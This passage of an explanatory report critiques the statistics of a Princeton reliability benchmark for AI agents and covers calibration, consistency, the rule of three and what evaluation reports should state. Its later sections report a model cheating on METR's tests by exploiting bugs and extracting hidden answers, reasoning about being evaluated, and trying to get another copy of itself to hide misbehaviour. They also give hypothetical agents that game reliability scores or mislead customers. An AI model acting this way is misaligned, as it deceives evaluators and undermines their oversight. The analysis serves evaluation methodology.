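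| Safety | 0.551 | 0.968 | 0.962 |

These figures fit three runs of each task, not the planned five. The accuracies equal 16, 47 and 62 successes out of 78 runs, and none of them is possible with 130 runs. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9, so the outcome consistencies correspond to exactly seven, six and five mixed tasks. The whole improvement in outcome consistency from Haiku to GPT-5.5 comes from two tasks.

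The gain in overall reliability looks smaller on some scales than on others. From Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 59 points and reliability by only 0.18, but reliability started much higher and had less room to rise. Between the same two models, the failure rate fell by a factor of 3.9, and the gap between reliability and a perfect score shrank by a factor of 2.6. Reliability still improved less by this measure, but the difference is smaller.

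In their blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't believe this will happen, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. That expectation is a reason to compare scores by their shortfalls from 100% as well as by percentage points.

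### Is the score independent of accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of raw accuracy. The blog post similarly says that gains in accuracy don't automatically lead to gains in reliability. Two of the formulas contradict this at high accuracy.

The average of (2p−1)² over tasks is at least (2m−1)², where m is the average success rate, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. An agent with 95% accuracy therefore has an outcome consistency of at least 0.9², or 0.81, however its failures are distributed across tasks.

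The Brier score also rises with accuracy. Suppose an agent knows its overall success rate, m, but can't tell which tasks it is more likely to get right, so it states m as its confidence on every task. Its Brier score is then 1 − m(1−m).

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Brier score if the agent knows only its average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.95 |
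| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 |

If such an agent improves from a 50% to a 95% chance of success on every task, these two measures alone raise its overall reliability by 0.16. The gap between the first and last of the 15 agents on the dashboard is 0.18.

At the other extreme, an agent that always fails has an outcome consistency of 1. The dashboard's averages over the two benchmarks have roughly the U-shape this implies. Outcome consistency is 0.80 for the agent with 16.7% accuracy, 0.55 for one with 50.3%, and 0.87 for one with 79.0%.

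This affects two of the researchers' interpretations. They report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task. But smaller models also fail more often, which can make them look consistent. On GAIA, the researchers expected tasks of medium difficulty to be the least consistent, but found that consistency usually rose or fell steadily with difficulty. An agent whose accuracy drops from 90% to 50% as tasks get harder can become less consistent, while one whose accuracy drops from 50% to 10% can become more consistent. The researchers suggest that low accuracy explains the high consistency of some models on hard tasks.

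Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92. By dimension, it is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. The formulas guarantee part of this correlation, but more capable agents may also really be more reliable. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task is steadier than one that succeeds half the time, so the measure isn't wrong, but it does depend on accuracy.

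The appendix of the final paper still describes outcome consistency as normalised for the agent's accuracy, which would be a different measure. That measure is the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 minus the ratio of the within-task variance to m(1−m), the total variance at accuracy m. Corrected for the small number of runs, it is 0.68 for GPT-5.2 on τ-bench and 0.61 for GPT-5.5, whereas GPT-5.5 scores higher on outcome consistency. The two models differ by one mixed task, so neither ranking is strong evidence of a difference between them, but the choice of normalisation can change which model looks steadier.

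### Better calibration, uneven discrimination

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. They also report that discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, has improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. AUROC, which measures discrimination, ranges from 0.54 to 0.75 across the dashboard's 15 agents. The most accurate agent (80.0%) has an AUROC of only 0.54, so its confidence hardly distinguishes the tasks it solved from the ones it failed.

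An agent's calibration can improve without the agent getting better at judging its own work. For example, an agent that always claims 90% confidence becomes better calibrated as its accuracy approaches 90%. The next table compares the measured τ-bench scores with those of an imaginary agent that has the same accuracy and reports 90% confidence after every run.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
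|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, measured | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Calibration, always 90% | 0.305 | 0.703 | 0.895 |
| Brier score, measured | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Brier score, always 90% | 0.354 | 0.672 | 0.826 |
| AUROC, measured | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| AUROC, always 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The constant forecast's scores are within 0.03 of every calibration and Brier score. Nearly all of the improvement from Haiku to GPT-5.5 on these two measures could therefore have come from higher accuracy. Higher accuracy could also account for most of the gain in overall reliability between these models, because most of that gain came from the Brier score.

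This doesn't prove that the models' confidence stayed constant, and results from three models on one benchmark can't show whether other models behave the same way. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 consistently understated its chance of success, which a fixed confidence of 90% could not explain. GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.720 also suggests some ability to recognise failures, although with only 16 failed runs the standard error is about 0.07.

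The τ-bench comparison supports the researchers' advice to track calibration and discrimination separately. It also shows a weakness in their overall score, which includes discrimination only through the Brier score.

### Similar actions in a different order

All 15 agents on the dashboard score higher for their mix of actions than for the order of those actions, with averages of 0.84 and 0.70. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and infer that current agents struggle to plan.

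Part of the pattern may follow from the formulas. The paper bases the mix score on the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the order score on the scaled edit distance. If two runs use actions in different proportions, it takes some edits just to match the proportions, before any to correct the order. The divergence is never larger than the difference in proportions (half the sum of the absolute differences), and that difference is never larger than the scaled edit distance. With these definitions, no agent could score higher for order than for mix.

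Princeton University's *Methodology*, an older description of the software, uses the square root of the divergence instead, which allows the order score to be the higher of the two. For example, if one run has ten searches and another has nine searches followed by a read, the edit distance is 0.1, the divergence is 0.05, and its square root is 0.23. The fact that all 15 agents have the same pattern is therefore informative if the published scores use the square root, but if they use the plain divergence, only the size of the gap is informative. In either case, an agent that reads two files in a different order or takes an extra step lowers its order score without necessarily planning badly.

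According to the same description, the trajectory comparison uses only successful runs. Claude 3 Haiku has 16 successful runs on τ-bench and seven mixed tasks, so at most seven of the 26 tasks can have two or more successes to compare. GPT-5.5's score covers far more tasks, so the two models' scores could differ partly because they cover different tasks.

Resource consistency combines several sources of variation. The software includes running time and the delay of each call in the score, so a busy server can lower the score of an agent that takes the same steps every time.

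### How demanding are the robustness tests?

The robustness measures come closest to separating the sources of uncertainty, because the researchers change one condition and compare the results. They report that models handle technical faults well but remain sensitive to reworded prompts. On the dashboard, eight of the 15 agents have a perfect score for fault robustness, including the three with the lowest accuracy. Prompt robustness ranges from 0.76 to 0.96.

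The fault test is milder than it first seems. The software selects 20% of tool calls for a fault, but then retries each of those calls up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. According to the published code outline, this happens before the agent receives anything. The share of calls that actually fail is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021.

A run with ten tool calls has only a 19% chance of containing a failed call. Perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent can recover from faults, since most short runs would contain none.

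Some paraphrases may also change the difficulty of a task. In the paper's example, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city.

Comparing average accuracies can hide an effect. If an agent solves 13 of 26 tasks with the original wording and the other 13 with the new wording, its prompt robustness, the ratio of the two accuracies, is 1, although the rewording changed every result. Capping the ratio at 1 also hides any improvement under the new conditions.

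Small drops are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5.5's score of 0.919 for changed data formats is consistent with a fall from 62 successes to 57. Given the model's within-task variance and 78 runs under each condition, the score has a standard error of about 0.05, so the drop is only about one and a half times that.

### Does capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections, one of which is that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. They agree that this is true of a perfect agent, which always succeeds and can always state full confidence, but current agents are far from perfect and new benchmarks keep getting harder. Two agents can also have the same accuracy while one always fails on the same identifiable tasks and the other fails unpredictably. Developers can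 work around the first agent's failures more easily.

The formulas support this reply for most current agents. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. The range narrows to 0.81–1 at 95% accuracy and 0.96–1 at 99%, so outcome consistency becomes mostly redundant with accuracy well before an agent is perfect. High accuracy sets no such floor for AUROC or robustness. For example, an agent with 99% accuracy can still be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

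In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues consider whether people might tolerate unpredictable failures at 99% accuracy. For high-stakes autonomous work, they think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictability stopped mattering. This is a judgement about acceptable risk that the experiments don't test.

The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. The researchers agree, and they let users drop or reweight measures. They add that an agent with several strategies may cope better with obstacles. Outcome consistency can even fall when an agent improves. If an agent goes from always failing a task to succeeding half the time, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0.

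### Weights, judges and missing dimensions

Letting users choose the weights makes the profile more useful but the ranking less meaningful. The top three agents on the dashboard have overall scores of 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85. If a user cares only about the outcomes of repeated runs and drops the trajectory and resource measures, the three agents' order reverses when calculated from the rounded figures, and their new scores are all within 0.01 of one another.

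A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a website for public reviews, criticised the equal weights and the lack of guidance on changing them. A bank, for example, might care far more about harmful errors than about variable costs. The reviewer also asked whether the measures are correlated, because correlated measures would make the score count the same property more than once. On the dashboard, the correlations between the three averaged dimensions are fairly low, between about 0.2 and 0.4.

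But equal weights don't give the dimensions equal influence. Predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84 over the 15 agents, while consistency and robustness each span only 0.15. Predictability therefore accounts for about 70% of the variance in the overall score, if the covariance between each pair of dimensions is split equally between them. Predictability is based on one question put to the agent after each run, so most of the ranking reflects that question.

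The reviewer doubted that such self-reported confidence is a good basis for the predictability score. Rabanser and colleagues reply in the paper that people who use leading models through ordinary interfaces have no other method, because those interfaces don't expose the models' internal probabilities. But these users can also run an agent several times and compare the results. Bouchard and Chauhan did this, and it worked about as well as self-assessment. The Princeton experiments already include the repeated runs needed for this comparison.

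Safety scores depend on ratings from another language model, GPT-4o, which both the reviewer and the researchers acknowledge may be unreliable. The formula that converts these ratings into scores is also lenient. GPT-4o's instructions describe ratings from 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula treats them as medium and gives them a weight of 0.5.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, proposes two further dimensions, recoverability and governability, for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory. The Princeton profile measures neither directly. If an agent cancels the wrong ticket, its score doesn't reflect whether it notices and restores the booking before the customer reaches the airport, unless the judge's severity rating happens to account for this.

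## What can a reliability score not establish?

A reliability score describes how one model behaved in one scaffold, on one set of tasks, under particular conditions and over a particular period. If any of these changes, the score may change too. For example, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of how agents handle faulty tools, reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls as message text in about two turns per trial, instead of using the structured form that the software required. Those calls never ran. The same model might have scored differently in a scaffold that recognised them.

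Engineers in older fields make a stronger claim about reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite the classical definition, the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated operating conditions. Applying this definition requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands on the system and limits on the conditions it will meet. They argue that language model agents have none of these yet, and they offer their twelve measures as a working substitute.

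A good reliability score does not establish that an agent is safe, that it will work equally well for real customers, that the score itself is correct, or that the agent pursues the right goals. Each of these conclusions needs evidence beyond the score.

### A clean record and the rule of three

Suppose an agent breaks no rule in n independent runs. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

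(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 patients. For 130 runs, the bound is 2.3%, and an agent with that violation rate would still complete all 130 without a violation one time in 20.

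The Princeton design for τ-bench calls for 130 runs, made up of five repeats of each of 26 tasks. If the agent either always or never breaks a rule on a given task, the repeats add no information. There are then only 26 independent observations, and the bound is 10.9%.

Many agents will fall between these extremes. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in half of its runs on risky tasks and never on other tasks. Five runs of a risky task will include at least one violation 97% of the time. If 26 tasks are each run five times without a violation, the upper bound is 11.2% for the share of risky tasks and 5.6% for the violation rate.

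The bounds of 10.9% and 5.6% apply to new tasks of the same kind. The 2.3% bound applies to the average violation rate on the 26 tasks themselves, and it is valid even if the rate differs between tasks, as long as the repeats are independent.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* had the same problem with 24 recurring tasks. One of its solutions was to resample whole tasks at random to calculate intervals. This works when some tasks contain failures, but resampling 26 clean tasks always gives a violation rate of zero, so the interval would run from 0 to 0. A clean record therefore needs the formula.

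| Independent observations, all clean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 26 | 10.9% |
| 130 | 2.3% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

The last two rows come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which applies the rule to sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful output. The largest set it reviews has 2,100 prompts. If a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts, a set of 313 prompts would fail to trigger it 73% of the time.

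*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty. Its 2,000 runs per model typically contained no failures, and results without failures couldn't show whether extra training on secure examples had made failures rarer. The paper therefore alters the model's logits so that failures become common, measures them there, and extrapolates back to the original model. This could save many runs, but it relies on the extrapolation being accurate and would be hard to apply to a hosted model that doesn't expose its logits.

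### Is the upper bound too pessimistic?

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that the rule of three ignores what people already know. In their example, radiologists switch to a new contrast medium, a substance that makes parts of the body easier to see on a scan. The old medium caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. Starting from the old medium's record instead, Winkler and colleagues estimate the new risk at 0.022%, with a 95% bound of 0.11%.

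An airline could reason similarly about a new agent. Suppose it treats its experience with the old agent as equivalent to one violation in 100 runs. In the usual Bayesian calculation, 130 clean runs of the new agent give an expected violation rate of 1/230, or 0.43%, and a 95% upper bound of 1.3%. This is a reasonable estimate if the new agent resembles the old one. If the new agent uses a different model, it may fail in ways the old agent never did, so the airline has less reason to give the old agent's record that much weight.

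### The standard in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets lower acceptable failure rates for failures with more severe consequences. For failures that would kill several people, the guideline is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. For minor failures, such as those that slightly increase the crew's workload, the reference value is one in 1,000.

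The comparison with aviation is rough, because agent runs and fare-rule violations are not equivalent to flight hours and plane crashes. But if each run counts as an hour, even the figure for minor failures would take about 3,000 independent runs without a failure to support, and the strictest figure would take 3 billion. At $0.62 per run, the price of GPT-5 in Mehta's coding experiment, those tests would cost about $1,900 and $1.9 billion.

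Aircraft makers can't show through testing alone that a system meets the strictest reliability target either. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. The FAA therefore also requires designs in which no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it considers numerical analysis alone generally insufficient.

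A similar safeguard for an airline's agent would be booking software that blocks forbidden changes. Adding a second model to check the first one's work is less dependable. If each model misses 1% of violations, both will miss only 0.01% when their errors are independent, but up to 1% when they misread the policy in the same way. Butler and Finelli raise this problem for separately written programs, where engineers can't assume that errors are independent.

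### Real customers and real requests

An agent's success rate can differ between testing and deployment partly because the mix of tasks differs. Suppose an airline's agent succeeds on 95% of ordinary bookings and 60% of refunds. If a tenth of the test tasks are refunds, it scores 91.5%. If half of the real requests are refunds, its success rate falls to 77.5%. An airline that knows its own mix of requests can correct for this difference, but not for kinds of requests that the test leaves out.

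Real customers also behave differently from simulated ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) summarises an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria took the customer's role in τ-bench's retail tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Agents succeeded less often with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, but more often on moderately difficult ones.

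Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average success rate but still distort a reliability score. Suppose that with real customers, an agent would succeed 30% of the time on a hard task and 60% on a moderate one, but with simulated customers it succeeds 20% and 70% of the time. The average is 45% in both cases. Outcome consistency, the average of (2p−1)² where p is the success rate on each task, is 0.10 with the real customers and 0.26 with the simulated ones.

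*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes gaps in behaviour from gaps in evaluation. The sample conversations in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) show a behavioural gap, since the simulated customers ask more questions and are more polite than people with the same task. An evaluative gap arises when automatic grading disagrees with the customer's experience. For example, an agent might leave the database in the right state after making the customer repeat her booking number four times.

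Rabanser and colleagues describe two failures in real use. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. Microsoft's Bing Chat became unstable in long conversations, so Microsoft limited their length. The researchers argue that systematically measuring calibration and consistency would detect such failures, but it could do so only if the tests included long conversations and questions about bereavement fares.

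An agent's surroundings also change after the test, when a company moves its database or a provider updates the model. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It measured the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

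| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

More runs could narrow the intervals, but they wouldn't settle which rule to use, because that depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how often the model will do the work as instructed should count cheating as failure. As a measure of what the model can do, that rule gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting cheating as success gives too high a figure if it couldn't. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far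 beyond the state of the art.

The scoring rule can change a consistency score too. If an agent solves a task honestly in half of its runs and cheats in the other half, its outcome consistency on that task is 1 when cheating counts as success and 0 when it counts as failure. If it cheats every time, its consistency is 1 under both rules.

Repeating runs doesn't correct a faulty answer key either. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 of τ-bench's airline tasks with results on the 26 that earlier work had checked. On the checked tasks, predictability and safety were better for almost every agent, but consistency didn't reliably improve. If the key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer five times looks overconfident but perfectly consistent.

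### Consistent behaviour with the wrong goal

Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its users intend. Suppose an airline trains an agent to close calls quickly, and the agent learns to tell every customer that their ticket is non-refundable. It could do this in every run, however customers phrase their requests. A test would catch the problem only if it included refundable tickets and checked whether the customers received refunds.

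Even a million clean runs wouldn't distinguish an agent that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. But much of the misbehaviour was easy to see, which limits this inference. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. To rule this out, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which they don't normally get in tests before release.

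### Optimising for the score

If good scores help developers sell agents, some developers will look for easy ways to raise them. An agent could solve one easy task out of 26 in every run, under every condition, and immediately give up on the other 25, for an accuracy of 3.8%. If it states 100% confidence on the task it solves and 0% on the rest, its outcome consistency, robustness and Brier score are all 1 by the Princeton formulas. If its actions and costs also stay the same between runs, its overall reliability is a perfect 1. Its safety score is also 1 because it breaks no rules.

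Anyone who saw this agent's accuracy would reject it, but other tricks are harder to spot. A developer could store the agent's first answer to each test task and return it on every repeat. The outcomes would be perfectly consistent, but new customers would not benefit.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend their measures as targets for improving agents, but warn that developers can game them. The two positions are compatible if the final test uses tasks, wordings and faults that the developers haven't seen. The researchers recommend benchmarks that generate new variants, for instance by renaming database fields, which would make stored answers much less useful.

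### Is an imperfect profile still useful?

Accuracy scores also come from a limited set of tasks, often with simulated users and a debatable scoring rule, and developers can train agents to score well on them. A reliability profile can at least distinguish an agent that occasionally misfiles documents from an equally accurate one that permanently deletes them, an example from Rabanser and colleagues.

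Bad results also support firmer conclusions than good ones. If an airline tolerates a violation rate of at most 0.1%, 130 independent runs without a violation can't show that an agent meets the limit. Five violations in 130 runs would be strong evidence that it doesn't, because the 95% lower bound on the violation rate would be 1.5%. Minimum scores are therefore a sensible way to keep unsuitable agents out of service. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring them before an agent moves from a pilot to full use, but warn against treating a passing score as sufficient.

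The reliability an agent needs depends partly on whether a person checks its work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to a programmer who reviews its suggestions but would be unacceptable for cancelling tickets without supervision.

### What should a report state?

A reported rate of 0% is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Some failures may also have occurred, since two in 500 is 0.4%, which rounds to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results at or near zero from several AI developers and found that the results measured different things. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task. An Anthropic result was based on a count of tasks, with 30 attempts at each. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded.

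For a reader to interpret a reliability score, the report should include at least the following:

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| System | The model version, scaffold, tools, settings and test dates |
| Tasks | Where they came from, how many there were, and which ones the evaluators left out and why |
| Runs | The number per task and the results for each task |
| Limits | The maximum time or number of steps, and how the score treats runs that reach it |
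| Users and tools | Whether they were real, simulated or recorded |
| Scoring | What counts as success or a violation, who or what graded the runs, and how the score treats cheating |
| Uncertainty | The number of failures, an interval, and whether the calculation treats runs or tasks as independent |
| Evaluators | Their relationship to the developer and whether the developer could block publication |

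Details such as the step limit can matter a great deal. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, 27% of trials ended because they reached it. If cheating or another disputed behaviour is common, the report should give the score under each reasonable scoring rule, as METR did. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

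The report on the 130 runs could say that the agent broke none of the listed rules in five runs of each of 26 airline tasks, with a simulated customer and a language model as judge. It should also give the 95% upper bound on the violation rate for new tasks of the same kind, which is 2.3% if all the runs are independent and about 11% if the task alone determines whether the agent breaks a rule.
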